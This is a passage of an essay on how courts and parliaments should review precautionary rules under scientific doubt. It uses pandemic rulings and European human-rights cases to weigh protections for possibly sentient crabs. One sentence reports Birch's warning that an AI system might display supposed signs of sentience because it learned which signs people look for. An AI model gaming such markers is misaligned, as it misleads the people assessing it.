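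Unlike the emergency brake, which had expired months before the court ruled on it, the vaccination rule was still in force. The judges therefore also asked whether the assumption behind it remained tenable in April 2022. The scientific organisations they consulted thought the vaccines still gave relevant protection against Omicron, so the court upheld the rule. The judges could make this second check because five months had brought a great deal of new data. Judges reviewing a crab-stunning rule after five months, however, would probably have no new evidence about crabs' minds.

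### Doubt that the state could have reduced

According to the ruling on schools, the state may continue to act on uncertain premises if researchers are unable to improve the data. But if better data is missing because of the state's own failure, for instance because it never passed a law allowing researchers to collect data in schools, the affected people's interest in being left alone carries more weight. The longer an intrusive measure lasts, the less the state may rely on assumptions about cause and effect that it could have checked.

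The judges applied the same idea to practical preparations. If the state wanted to close schools again, it would matter whether it had meanwhile taken sensible steps such as improving ventilation and digital teaching.

Restrictions on schooling in Germany had begun more than a year earlier, yet several expert bodies told the court that nobody had collected the data needed to design gentler measures in schools. The judges still found no failure serious enough to change the result. The law required an outside evaluation of the pandemic measures, a government-funded study was under way, and the closures under review had lasted just over two months, too short for new research to affect them.

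Some of the doubt about crabs is unavoidable, but research could reduce the rest. No government can find out which brain structures sentience requires by commissioning a study. But research funded by a modest grant might show whether a particular stunner reduces the nervous response to boiling water, or whether the farmed shrimps that Birch lists as investigation priorities behave in any of the ways that made crabs candidates for sentience. A state that did not investigate those questions for ten years could hardly call the remaining doubt unavoidable.

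The penalty for neglect works badly here, though, because it strengthens the case of the person whom the measure restricts. If ministers fail to fund research on stunning, the cook's complaint becomes stronger, and the crab may lose its protection because of the ministers' mistake. An industry might even benefit from discouraging research. The judges guarded against a similar result for people by holding that a state's failure to look for milder measures does not allow it to simply tolerate great dangers to life. Courts might not extend that safeguard to animals.

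The same ruling suggests a better penalty. The judges said that the longer a state fails to investigate a milder alternative, the less it may object that the alternative would cost the public more. By the same logic, a state that had never looked for a cheap and humane way to kill crabs could have to subsidise the expensive humane method, which would compensate cooks while keeping crabs protected.

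### Rules that failed

Courts did not uphold every measure. In the spring of 2020, Bavaria let people leave their homes only for good reasons, which did not include sitting on a park bench. Bavaria's highest administrative court found in 2021 that the rule was disproportionate because it defined the permitted reasons too narrowly, according to a summary in the state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2021). Bavaria appealed to the Federal Administrative Court and lost in November 2022.

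The Bavarian government then agreed to repay fines imposed between 1 and 19 April 2020 on people who had been outdoors alone or only with members of their own household, but not on people who had gone to a "corona party". The health minister, Klaus Holetschek, defended the restrictions by arguing that only fewer contacts could slow the spread of infection. That is a good argument for limiting meetings, but it hardly explains a ban on sitting outside alone.

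Judges did not need to know how dangerous the virus was or how well lockdowns worked to strike down the parts of a measure that went further than its purpose required. They could review rules protecting crabs in a similar way. Suppose a government wanted to stop restaurants from boiling crabs alive, but banned them from cooking crabs at all, including crabs that had already been killed quickly. Even a judge who accepted that crabs feel pain could object to the ban on cooking dead crabs, since they feel nothing.

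Timing and wording affected the results of other challenges. The Bavarian Constitutional Court (2021) upheld the version of the stay-at-home rule that applied in the last days of March 2020. In a January 2025 ruling reported by Gesetze Bayern, a Bavarian court upheld the curfew of the second pandemic winter, reasoning that a version with more exceptions would not have reduced contacts as much. The Federal Administrative Court, however, found Saxony's April 2020 ban on assemblies disproportionate, although the underlying statute was constitutional (Omnilex, *Untersagung von Versammlungen anlässlich der Corona-Pandemie*, 2023).

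### Canada and Strasbourg

Canada's Supreme Court first heard a constitutional challenge to a COVID-19 emergency measure in *Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador*, according to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). From the spring of 2020, the province barred most non-residents. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, could not join her family after her mother died suddenly. The province let her in ten days later, according to BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026).

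The Supreme Court of Canada (2026) held that Newfoundland and Labrador's travel ban limited the constitutional right to move within the country, but that the limit was justified. *Pandemic travel restrictions in N.L. violated rights, but justifiably* (Davidson, 2026) lists the reasons as rising case numbers, deaths and the scientific uncertainty of the time. The province could act before it had better evidence partly because the science was unsettled. This is precautionary reasoning within the *Oakes* test, although that test originally demanded "cogent and persuasive" evidence.

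The Supreme Court of Canada's ruling on Newfoundland and Labrador's travel ban may offer less support for protecting crabs than it seems to. *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights* (Mach, 2026) reports that the majority weighed the benefits to public health against what it called "temporary" limits on movement. A permanent rule could not be defended as temporary, so it would need to impose only a light burden. A requirement to stun crabs would meet that condition, but a ban on fishing for them would not.

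The European Court of Human Rights came close to setting a stricter standard. In *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale v. Switzerland*, an association of Geneva trade unions complained that a ban on public events had stopped it from holding a May Day demonstration in 2020. In March 2022, a chamber of the Court found a violation of the freedom of assembly by four votes to three. It criticised the blanket ban and said the Swiss courts had not effectively reviewed whether the ban was proportionate. In November 2023, the Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible because the association had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland. The chamber's judgment therefore has no legal force, and the Grand Chamber did not decide whether the ban was proportionate.

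### Were the judges too deferential?

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-liberties organisation behind one of the complaints about the curfew, accepts that the Constitutional Court examined the measures meticulously. It objects to the standard the court used, which asks only whether a decision was justifiable. That standard is not new, but many things seem justifiable in a pandemic. Thurau (2021), a journalist at the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, likewise concluded that the ruling gave lawmakers more freedom in the future.

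The criticism has merit, because several of the court's rules favoured the government. The judges asked only whether forecasts were tenable, accepted complainants' alternatives only if they were clearly as effective, and assessed each measure as part of a package. When pupils argued that closing schools had contributed little, the judges answered that its value depended on how it worked with the other restrictions. It is hard to see what evidence, other than proof that a measure had no effect, could have led the court to strike it down under these rules.

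In the court's defence, the deaths would have been irreversible, and the judges could not have run the missing experiments themselves. They sent detailed questions to outside experts, including critics of the government's approach, rather than simply taking the government's word for the science. They also held that the state may consider extensive curfews only in situations of extreme danger, which is a real but vague limit.

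This kind of deference would be more troubling in cases about sentience. The court relaxes its review when an important interest is at stake and knowledge is limited. In the pandemic, the importance of the interest did not depend on the uncertain facts, since human life is important whether or not curfews protect it. The importance of protecting crabs does depend on an uncertain fact, because if they feel nothing, stunning them prevents no pain. A judge who assumed that the interest was important would therefore skip the hardest question, which is whether crabs are sentient. And if limited knowledge were enough to justify deference, the state would have the most freedom to impose protections for the beings it knows least about, such as single-celled organisms. Courts should therefore require some positive evidence of sentience before deferring at all, as Birch does before calling a being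 a sentience candidate.

### Time limits

In the ruling on schools, the judges repeated the duty to monitor developments and amend the law if necessary, but called a fixed expiry date "usually a far better way" to ensure that a restriction ends on time. A measure with an expiry date lapses unless parliament debates it again and passes a new law. The judges said the short duration of the school closures was essential to making them acceptable.

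The case for closing schools could be expected to weaken, because a vaccination programme had just begun. Under the emergency brake, the restrictions also ended automatically wherever the infection rate stayed below the threshold for five working days.

An expiry date would work much less well for a rule that crabs must be stunned before they are boiled. If the rule ended after two years, scientists would probably still disagree about which brains can support sentience, so parliament would repeat the same debate. If parliament was busy with something else, cooks could go back to boiling crabs alive without any new evidence that crabs feel less. Some restaurants might also put off buying a stunner in the hope that the rule would lapse. Expiry dates protect people when governments forget to lift restrictions, but crabs can't vote, so they are more at risk of being left unprotected.

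Setting a fixed date for review while keeping the rule in force would work better for crabs. A rule can also have both review dates and an expiry date. Courthouse News reports a proposal for a general vaccine mandate in Germany that would have required a review every three months and expired at the end of 2023. For crabs, an expiry date makes sense for any part of a rule that depends on a question research can answer by then. For instance, lawmakers could require one type of stunner for three years while scientists compare it with another.

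### Stricter demands over time

The judges wanted better evidence the longer a restriction lasted, because the state had had more time to learn and because the burden might grow. Each school closure, for example, widened the gaps left by earlier ones, so the next would be harder to justify.

The burden of stunning crabs probably does not grow in this way. A restaurant buys the equipment once, and its cooks get quicker with practice. A ban on catching crabs would be different, because fishing communities might lose skills and businesses they could not easily recover.

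A court that demanded steadily stronger proof of sentience would eventually strike down the stunning rule just because research on consciousness is slow. The exception for doubt that researchers cannot resolve prevents this, but it also lets a provisional rule become permanent, as the European Commission's principle of review would. The best answer is to keep the rule's burden light enough to be acceptable even if the doubt never ends, and to demand better evidence only where someone could obtain it.

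### What a review clause can achieve

During the pandemic, reviewers could check a forecast against the infections and hospital admissions of the following weeks, but no later event will show whether the crabs that cooks boiled last year were in pain. Reviewers of a rule requiring restaurants to stun animals before cooking them could still establish whether restaurants comply, what it costs them, and whether a cheaper or quicker method has become available. They could also add species to the rule when new studies find signs of sentience, or drop some when other researchers fail to reproduce an important result, such as the effect of morphine on crabs.

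A review can improve a rule's method and scope without settling the question that made the rule controversial. Useful findings may come after eight months or after twelve years, so it makes sense to let new evidence trigger reviews in addition to the scheduled ones. One such trigger would be the failure of a study that lawmakers had relied on.

Later reviewers also need to know what the original lawmakers relied on. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2022) upheld a lockdown for unvaccinated people after finding that the authorities had sufficiently documented the basis for their decision. Such a record would be even more useful for a rule protecting crabs, because the officials who wrote it may have retired by the time the science changes.

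The German court asked its experts why reliable knowledge about the spread of the virus was missing, if it was, and how to remedy that. This would be a good question to start a review with. If scientists were asked the same about crab sentience, they might answer that nobody has done the experiment, or that nobody knows what experiment to do. If the experiment is known but hasn't been done, the government should pay for it before the next review.

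## Who decides contested facts and values

Even after scientists have run the missing experiments, somebody will have to decide whether the evidence about crabs is strong enough to act on and how great a burden it justifies. Judges often leave such decisions to a parliament or, in international courts, to the state concerned. They have several reasons for this, some of which apply to doubts about sentience much better than others.

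### Why an international court holds back

In 1971 police in London seized hundreds of copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for pupils with a frank section on sex. English courts convicted its publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed. He argued that this violated his freedom of expression, and pointed out that translations circulated freely in most other member states of the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him in the *Handyside case* of 1976.

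The European Court of Human Rights found no uniform European conception of morals. It thought that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", are usually better placed than an international judge to decide what morals require there and whether a restriction is necessary. The discretion this leaves to states is called the margin of appreciation. The Court still checks whether a government's reasons are relevant and sufficient, and it has the final say.

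Other countries allowed the book, but this did not help Handyside. The European Convention on Human Rights permits states to restrict speech but never obliges them to, so a country may ban what its neighbours allow. By the same reasoning, one country could ban boiling crabs alive while its neighbour allowed it.

The margin is usually wider when a question is morally sensitive or European states have no common approach to it. It is narrower when an important freedom is at stake, such as the freedom to take part in public debate. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights treated animal protection as a subject of such debate. A government would therefore have little room to silence a campaign against boiling crabs, even though it would have wide discretion over whether to ban the practice.

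A national court can't defend its restraint in the same way, because its judges live in the country whose morals are in dispute. They usually defer to parliament because voters elected it and it has more time and staff to investigate. Borowski lists the two kinds of deference separately. Deference to parliament addresses an objection that the German constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde pressed in the 1990s, that judges who strike down statutes by balancing take over the work of democratic politics. The Strasbourg margin addresses a different concern and covers national courts as well as legislators, so a British judge can't use it to decide how far to trust Parliament about crabs.

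Confusing the two can leave a law without any real check. National judges might uphold it because it falls within the margin of appreciation, and the Strasbourg judges might then uphold it because the national judges did, without either court deciding whether the reasons for the law were good enough.

### Deference on facts and on values

Judges can defer to parliament on questions of fact or of value. In the Codetermination case, German judges distinguished levels of strictness for reviewing forecasts, which later events can prove wrong. No experiment can correct parliament's view of how much a crab's pain matters compared with a cook's time. Judges who defer to that view do so because voters can replace the politicians who hold it.

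The argument from local knowledge mainly supports deference on values. A Portuguese minister may well know better than a judge in Strasbourg what Portuguese people think about boiling crabs, but has no such advantage on facts about a crab's nervous system, which don't vary by country.

Decisions about sentience involve both facts and values. Whether crabs feel pain is a factual question, but nobody can prove the answer, so someone has to choose how much evidence is enough. That choice should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose two scientists agree about every experiment on farmed shrimps. One would protect the shrimps now because she thinks ignoring real suffering would be terrible. The other would wait because unnecessary rules could cost farmers their income. They disagree about values, but each might present the conclusion as a finding about whether the evidence is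 "sufficient".

A court that accepts an official finding of insufficient evidence may therefore be accepting a value judgement that nobody has defended. The court could ask the government to report the experimental findings separately from the standard of proof it applied and its reasons for applying it. Judges could then rely on scientists for the findings and on parliament for the standard, provided that parliament chose the standard itself and didn't just adopt an adviser's.

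### Leaving states to decide who counts

The closest precedent for deferring on who counts is the European Court of Human Rights' *Vo v. France* (2004). A doctor's negligence had ended a woman's wanted pregnancy after almost six months. French courts held that a fetus could not be the victim of unintentional homicide. She complained that France had failed to protect the right to life, which the Convention grants to "everyone" without defining the word.

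The judges left each state to decide when the right to life begins. Most states, including France, had not settled how to protect the unborn, and there was no European consensus on the scientific and legal definition of the beginning of life. The judges thought it "neither desirable, nor even possible as matters stand" to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child is a person under the Convention. Goldman (2005) suggests that this approach may have let them avoid a controversial ruling. States usually have less discretion over more important rights, and few rights matter more than the right to life. They kept their discretion here because the doubt was about who holds the right.

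The judges held by fourteen votes to three that even assuming the right to life applied, France had done enough, because the woman could have sued for damages in the administrative courts. Judge Rozakis, joined by four colleagues, agreed with the result but objected that the majority had tested French law against the requirements of a right while refusing to say whether the right applied. He thought the majority's own survey of European law showed that the unborn have some protection but no right to life under the Convention.

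His criticism of the reasoning is fair, but the method could be useful in cases about sentience. A court reviewing weak rules on killing crabs could assume for the sake of argument that crabs feel pain. If the rules would be adequate even then, the court wouldn't need to decide whether crabs do. Otherwise, it would have to decide or defer to someone else's answer.

*Vo* is only a partial precedent. The dispute was about legal status and the right to life, and the majority did not base its answer on what a fetus can feel. The judges also stressed that the law could protect the fetus through its mother, whose interests coincided with its own. A crab in a restaurant kitchen has no such protector, because the cook's interests conflict with its own.

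Relying on consensus is also risky for animals. If many governments leave crabs unprotected because protection is inconvenient, judges may find no common European approach and cite this as a reason to defer to each government.

### Checking how parliament reached its decision

Judges who don't want to decide a contested question themselves can still examine how carefully others decided it. In *Animal Defenders*, a campaign group wanted to show an advertisement on British television. According to Ó Fathaigh's *Animal Defenders v UK* (2013), the advertisement showed a girl playing a caged primate while a voice described how people mistreat primates. British law banned all paid political advertising on television and radio, including by campaign groups. The European Court of Human Rights said that the state's margin of appreciation was in principle narrow, because such groups act as public watchdogs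 much as the press does, but it upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

The majority relied heavily on the ban's history. An official committee had reviewed and supported it in 1998. In 2001 the Strasbourg court found that Switzerland had violated free speech by applying a similar ban, so British ministers had to explain why they still wanted theirs. They published a draft bill, consulted specialist bodies and disclosed their legal advice. Parliament passed the ban in 2003 without a dissenting vote, and two British courts later examined it in detail.

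The judges gave these reviews "considerable weight". They said the central question was whether parliament had stayed within its margin, not whether it should have adopted a less restrictive rule. But they also took into account that the ban covered only paid political advertising on radio and television, and that the group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet. Ó Fathaigh thinks the ruling introduced a new method of reviewing blanket bans and departed substantially from earlier cases.

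In 2010, German judges struck down the rules on hen cages after reviewing the procedure used to make them, without deciding whether the cages were cruel. A court could review a decision about crabs in the same way.

However, the Strasbourg judges also mentioned that parliament had been unanimous, and unanimity means less when the decision affects animals. If every member supports a restriction on people, including their own voters, that is some evidence that the restriction is acceptable, whereas no member will be harmed if they are wrong to leave crabs unprotected.

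### Experts on the evidence, citizens on the precautions

Birch would have experts judge the scientific question of whether an animal is a sentience candidate. A citizens' panel, ideally a random sample of at least 150 people, would then judge the political question of which precautions are proportionate. Elected politicians would still make the laws and could amend or reject the panel's recommendations.

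Birch wants to prevent what he calls the "tyranny of expert values". In March 2020, British scientific advisers urged the government to close schools. They were experts on infection, but their advice also assumed that preventing a shortage of intensive-care beds mattered more than the harm to children. Birch objects that a few advisers made this choice for the whole of society, though he doesn't claim that they were wrong. He thinks a committee of ethicists would have had no more right to make that choice.

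He also doubts the usual democratic alternatives. Election campaigns are rarely about how to handle such risks, and parties have most to gain from serving people who vote. A referendum would avoid party politics, but a country can hardly hold a well-informed one every time new evidence about crabs appears.

Birch once worried that citizens without scientific training would just repeat experts' opinions. He changed his mind after answering questions from public panels on genome editing in 2021 and 2022, where people deferred to experts on science but often disagreed with them about values. This is limited evidence because it is one participant's impression. Birch also argues that ordinary people collectively know a great deal about human joys and sufferings. That knowledge helps them judge how a rule would affect cooks, but not what boiling is like for a crab, which Birch says experts don't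 know either.

A random sample of 150 people might include nobody who fishes for crabs. Polling companies usually want at least 1,000 people, but discussion works best in groups of 10 to 25. Birch would have the whole panel hear the evidence, split up to discuss it and come back together to vote. The panel could also co-opt members to speak for a small group such as crab fishers, or for the crabs, but it would not have to. Birch accepts this because he wants the public to have confidence in the result, but it means crabs get a spokesperson only if humans choose to give them one.

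The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that even a perfectly representative panel would require everyone else to defer to a discussion they took no part in. Suppose a panel became convinced that the law should make everyone vegan. Imposing that view on an unpersuaded public would be undemocratic, but parliament, or voters in a referendum, would probably ignore it. Birch agrees that nobody should defer to a panel on such a radical law, but he thinks politicians have good reason to defer on narrower questions, where people already accept that they should take *some* proportionate precaution. If a panel contradicted a government's central policies, for instance by recommending a moratorium on AI to a government elected to invest in it, he would want a referendum.

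Experts can also influence a panel by choosing its options. Experts drew up the shortlists for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy. As far as Birch can tell, they left out the Green Party's plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 per tonne by 2030. Options can also be too broad to guide a decision. Almost all the members supported better forest management, but this didn't help the government choose between party promises that ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. Birch proposes publishing the options well in advance and letting outside groups add others, as long as they are feasible. Someone would still have to decide what is feasible, and an industry might be quick to call a humane method impractical.

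Under Birch's division of labour, experts also make an important value judgement when they decide whether it would be *irresponsible* to ignore possible sentience. If they set that standard too high for farmed shrimps, no panel will discuss how to protect them. Citizens could instead set a general standard for how strong the evidence must be, and scientists could apply it to each species.

### Those who cannot vote

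Judges defer to elected politicians partly because people who dislike a law can vote against the politicians who passed it, but crabs can't vote. The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely built a theory of judicial review around failures of representation in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*. He thought judges should generally leave choices between values to elected lawmakers, but step in when those in power block the ways others could replace them, or when a majority's representatives systematically disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice. Schacter's *Ely and the idea of democracy* calls the book an extrapolation of "footnote four" of a 1938 judgment, in which the US Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against isolated minorities might call for closer review.

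If we extend Ely's argument to animals, judges should trust parliament least when it leaves animals unprotected. Judges have less reason to distrust a rule that makes cooks stun crabs, because cooks can vote and lobby. Religious minorities can vote too, but a majority can easily outvote them, so the same argument would support close scrutiny of the Belgian slaughter decrees.

The argument's implications for *Animal Defenders* are less clear, because a judge who wanted politics to stay open to animal advocates could have voted either way. Animals depend on people to speak for them, and the advertising ban closed one way of doing so. But the government argued that without the ban, richer opponents could answer one advertisement with many of their own. Animal Defenders' own evidence was that businesses spend more on advertising in a day than non-governmental organisations do in a year.

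*The Coherentism of Democracy* recounts objections from critics such as Laurence Tribe and Ronald Dworkin, who argued that Ely's approach relies on controversial value judgements as much as openly moral approaches do. The objection is especially strong for animals, because a judge can't say that politics has failed crabs without first believing that politicians owe crabs consideration. Lacking a vote isn't enough to justify stricter review, since pebbles can't vote either, so judges would first need some evidence of sentience.

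Another reply is that judges have no better access to the minds of animals or machines than politicians do. They can't see whether a crab is in pain, and Birch warns that an AI system might display supposed signs of sentience because it or its designers learned which signs people look for. Judges may also be biased, since some of them eat crab.

That is a good reason for judges not to replace parliament's reading of the evidence with their own. It is a weaker reason to avoid review altogether, because Ely's argument requires only that judges depend less than politicians do on voters and industries that benefit from ignoring crabs, not that they understand crabs better. A judge with a secure post can insist that ministers consider the animals and explain why they found the evidence insufficient. The judge can also demand a fuller explanation than usual because the animals have no vote.

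Other proposals would reduce the need for judges to correct political decisions. Powell (2025), in *Multispecies Democracy*, reports that giving nonhumans votes has not won lasting support, and that advocates instead want people to act as proxies for nonhumans. In an essay for Sarx, the political theorist Robert Garner expects more deliberative forms of democracy to help animals because businesses that exploit them would have less influence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, by contrast, expect panels to favour human interests. In *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?*, Garner also suggests that constitutions could protect animals' rights from majorities, as many already protect human rights. Judges would then have more power to help animals, but would also have to decide which animals hold those rights.

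## Whether suffering and liberty can be weighed, and whether rights forbid it

Any judge, parliament or citizens' panel that decides on protections for crabs has to compare an animal's possible pain with a person's freedom. Some legal scholars think nobody can do this rationally, because the two have no common measure. Others think judges should not try, because rights exist to stop the state from trading one person's interests against everybody else's.

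### Lines and stones

In 1988 the US Supreme Court weighed a state's interest in one of its laws against the burden the law placed on trade with other states. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that this was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, examines the argument behind the remark. Applied to crabs, it has three steps:

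1. To find that a gain justifies a burden, a judge must measure both on the same scale.
2. No scale measures both a cook's freedom and a crab's suffering.
3. The result therefore depends on the judge's own preferences, which makes it arbitrary.

Stavros Tsakyrakis, one of the critics Petersen cites, also complained that talk of weights disguises moral choices as measurements. A judge could call the burden on cooks "light" and the benefit to crabs "moderate" without explaining why a crab's pain matters. Francisco Urbina argued that if balancing is a kind of calculation, it fails for lack of a common measure, and if it is open-ended moral reasoning, it gives judges hardly any guidance.

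The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott accepts that judges often have to choose between interests with no common measure. He doubts that this alone makes their rulings lawless. Disputes have to end, and it can be reasonable to give someone the power to end them even when the reasons on each side don't determine the answer.

### Ranking without a unit

The claim that judges need a common scale is the weakest step in the argument. Petersen draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to distinguish *commensurable* things from *comparable* ones. Two things are commensurable if a common unit shows how much more one is worth than the other, and comparable if someone can rank them, which is much easier. Most people would rank a great novel above a dull one without a unit of literary merit.

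Petersen gives the example of pneumoencephalography, an extremely painful procedure that doctors used to see the structure of the brain. If a court ordered it to help prosecute a minor offence, almost everyone would call the order disproportionate. They would be ranking a person's pain above a public interest without needing a unit of measurement.

Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, replies to Petersen that constitutional interests are more like apples and oranges, which people can put on the same scale or price in the same currency, than like lines and stones. He takes the comparison from the American lawyer T. Alexander Aleinikoff, who asked for a scale that does not depend on judges' personal preferences. Borowski follows Alexy in proposing that the scale be each interest's importance "from the point of view of the constitution". If the constitution doesn't make that importance clear,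 judges have to establish it by rational argument.

This viewpoint helps only a little with crabs. The German Basic Law protects both occupational freedom and, in Article 20a, animals, so a court has a reason to compare them. But Article 20a does not specify how much an animal's suffering should count, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the judges' arguments.

Borowski argues that reason settles some balancing cases, and enough of them to make the method worthwhile. He rejects both the view that it settles none and the view that it settles all. He says critics often wrongly attribute the second view to supporters of balancing. Even Aleinikoff, whom critics often cite, agreed that judges can occasionally tell that one interest outweighs another.

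Suppose everyone knew that boiling caused crabs severe pain. A cook who boiled them alive to save two seconds would clearly be wrong, and so would a government that closed every port to spare one crab a moment's discomfort. A rule requiring small restaurants to buy expensive stunners would be much harder to judge.

### Attempts to do without a common unit

Petersen objects that Alexy's weight formula multiplies and divides values that, as Alexy conceded, nobody can measure exactly enough for such arithmetic. Borowski replies that lawyers can justify the formula's three grades almost as easily as a simple ranking, and that these grades permit the arithmetic.

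That reply doesn't make the choice of numbers any less open to question. Borowski argues more convincingly that judges need only a ranking. If the harm to crabs is greater than the burden on cooks, it doesn't matter by how much.

Doubt about sentience complicates this. A judge may be sure that severe pain is worse than the cost of a stunner but not know whether a *chance* of severe pain is worse. The judge would have to rank the risk against the cost, as people do when they buy a smoke alarm, usually without calculating anything. But reasonable people disagree more about such rankings than about those where the harm is certain.

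Petersen discusses two proposals for weighing interests mathematically without a common unit. Paul-Erik Veel adapts the mathematician John Nash's solution for bargaining between people whose satisfaction nobody can compare. Under each measure, each interest gets a score on its own scale. The judge subtracts each interest's required minimum from its score, multiplies the two remainders and prefers the measure with the higher product. The scores below are invented, with a minimum of 3 for cooks' freedom and 1 for crabs' welfare.

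| Measure | Cooks' freedom | Crabs' welfare | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 − 3 = 7 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 7 |
| Duty to stun | 9 − 3 = 6 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 36 |

The duty to stun wins. Doubling every number on the crabs' scale, including the minimum, would double both products without changing which is larger, so the two scales don't need a common unit. But the choice of minimum can decide the result. If the minimum for cooks were 8.9, the product would be 1.1 without a rule and 0.6 with the duty, so the duty would lose.

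Christoph Engel would instead express each effect as a share of the largest possible effect:

> (gain ÷ greatest possible gain) − (cost ÷ greatest possible cost) > threshold

With a threshold of zero, a measure that adds 20% to the line and takes 10% off the stone is justified. Petersen objects that this treats the two interests as equally important, which they may not be. He also doubts that anyone could supply the percentages. It is already hard to decide whether banning a film that ridicules a religion restricts artistic freedom modestly or severely, and harder still to decide whether the ban removes 30% or 50% of that freedom.

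Engel's method works even worse for beings that may not be sentient. If crabs feel nothing, the greatest possible reduction in their suffering is zero, and the judge would have to divide by zero. If they can suffer even slightly, removing all of that suffering would count as much as removing all of the cook's freedom. The method leaves out how much the animal can suffer, one of the things a judge most needs to consider.

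### When neither option is better

Sometimes neither of two options seems better, yet they are not exactly equal, because a small improvement to one would not make it the right choice. Grant (2014), in an Oxford thesis on judicial reasoning, argues that even a large improvement may not be enough. A judge who can't decide whether a rule requiring stunning is worth its cost might still be undecided if the price of stunners fell by half. Grant thinks it is reasonable to decide either way in such cases, but that the decision is also in a sense arbitrary.

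The objection is therefore strongest in close cases, where it mainly concerns who should decide. Parliaments constantly choose between interests with no common unit, such as privacy and crime prevention. Petersen suspects that critics who call balancing irrational mostly object to judges making policy, though he shares Ely's worry that parliaments neglect some groups.

Doing nothing also involves a comparison. A parliament that leaves cooks free to boil crabs alive has in effect ranked the cooks' savings above the risk to the crabs. If it can't show that this ranking is right, it can't defend the ranking by saying that the two have no common measure.

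Judges could try to avoid the problem by stopping at the necessity stage, before balancing, as Schlink recommends for reviewing legislation. Petersen thinks they would then balance while assessing necessity. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case, Germany argued that its minimum alcohol content for certain drinks protected consumers from being misled. The European Court of Justice preferred a label stating the alcohol content, although a label protects buyers slightly less well because some won't read it. The court is less willing to accept labels when life or health is at stake, so it already considers how important the aim is when it looks for a milder measure.

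Schlink agrees that the state should not use a painful brain procedure to prosecute a minor offence, but he would reject the procedure because its aim is not legitimate. Yet prosecuting minor offences is normally a legitimate aim, and it becomes questionable only when one compares it with the pain.

### The pain of an unfamiliar mind

The difficulty of comparing a crab's pain with a cook's freedom seems to come mostly from our ignorance of what the crab feels, rather than from its pain being inherently harder to compare than a human patient's. If scientists discovered everything about what a crab feels in boiling water, including how bad it is for the crab, comparing that pain with the price of a stunner would be much like comparing a patient's pain with the price of an anaesthetic.

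Some of the difficulty of weighing suffering against liberty would probably remain. People often trade pain against freedom in their own lives, for instance when they pay for an anaesthetic or refuse one so that they can drive home, and a judge can use such choices as a rough guide. Crabs don't choose between their own pain and the freedom to run a restaurant, so a judge has no similar guide for weighing a crab's pain against a restaurant owner's freedom.

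Animals do make other trade-offs. *Ethics for a large sentient world* (Birch, 2026) describes bees that stood on a hot pad to reach food only when they couldn't get a high-quality reward any other way. In a 2023 study, researchers gave fruit flies receptors for capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. The flies ran about and rubbed their mouthparts after tasting it, and those raised on food containing it starved.

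If these insects are sentient, the experiments give some idea of how bad an experience is for them compared with going without food. The bees' behaviour is the better evidence, because it changed with the quality of the reward. The flies may have rejected the food without knowing that they would starve. Neither experiment shows how an insect's bad experience compares with a human's, because each animal reveals only its own priorities.

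This problem is milder with people, because although judges cannot feel another person's pain, people have similar bodies and can describe what they feel. If a crab had a kind of bad experience that no human has ever had, a judge would struggle to call it light, moderate or serious. The comparison would be harder to make, not just less certain. But if the judge learned that crabs would give up almost anything to escape the experience, that would be a good reason not to call it light.

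### Rights as trumps

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps. Suppose a thousand residents would each feel slightly happier if their town stopped an unpopular sect from meeting. Their small gains might add up to more than the sect's loss. On Dworkin's view, that sum would not justify a ban, because people with a right do not have to show that respecting it benefits everyone else.

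The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to balancing for a related reason. In his view, a right imposes a duty on the state, whereas an interest can be satisfied to a greater or lesser degree. Once judges weigh a right against the public benefit of restricting it, a large enough benefit can defeat it, and the right becomes just another interest. Habermas also thought that judges have no rational standards for this weighing.

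Borowski answers that if Habermas were right about standards, reason could not settle even the easy balancing cases. The charge that balancing demotes rights does not apply to most rights in the European Convention and the Basic Law, which are qualified and so never had the status that Habermas fears they will lose. Only absolute rights come close to being trumps.

Dworkin himself allowed the state to restrict a right to protect a competing one, or for other "compelling reasons". But it is hard to see how anyone could decide which reasons are compelling without considering how much the restriction harms the person. Petersen also finds Dworkin's justification for treating rights as trumps too narrow. Dworkin appealed to human dignity and to the equal standing of weaker members of society, but some rights have little to do with dignity, and some protect people already privileged. A restaurant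 chain's freedom to boil crabs is a good example.

Balancing can also produce rules that work much like trumps. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered how far the fear of libel suits would silence critics of officials. It ruled that public officials cannot win damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless they prove "actual malice". Later judges could apply that rule without weighing the interests again. Petersen calls this *definitional balancing* and values its predictability. Borowski prefers a presumption that judges can set aside, because a fixed rule can lead to the wrong result in an unusual case.

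Lawmakers could protect animals in the same way. They could weigh the interests once, then ban boiling crabs alive, with no exception for busy kitchens. The rule would be too strict when a cook occasionally had a good reason to break it, but nobody could argue case by case that saving a few minutes justified a crab's pain.

The best part of the trump argument is its objection to adding up small gains. A judge who only compares totals might let millions of slightly cheaper meals justify agony for a few animals. Balancing doesn't require such totals, and Alexy's scale barely responds to how many are affected. But the word "balancing" doesn't rule them out, so anyone who wants protection against them has to add it deliberately.

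### Animals in a contest with rights

When courts weigh animal welfare against human freedom, usually only the human has a right. Treating that right as a trump would protect animals less than balancing does. Religious freedom would have overridden the Belgian stunning decrees unless the public's concern for animals counted as compelling. The cook would have a weaker claim, because Dworkin denied that people have a general right to liberty.

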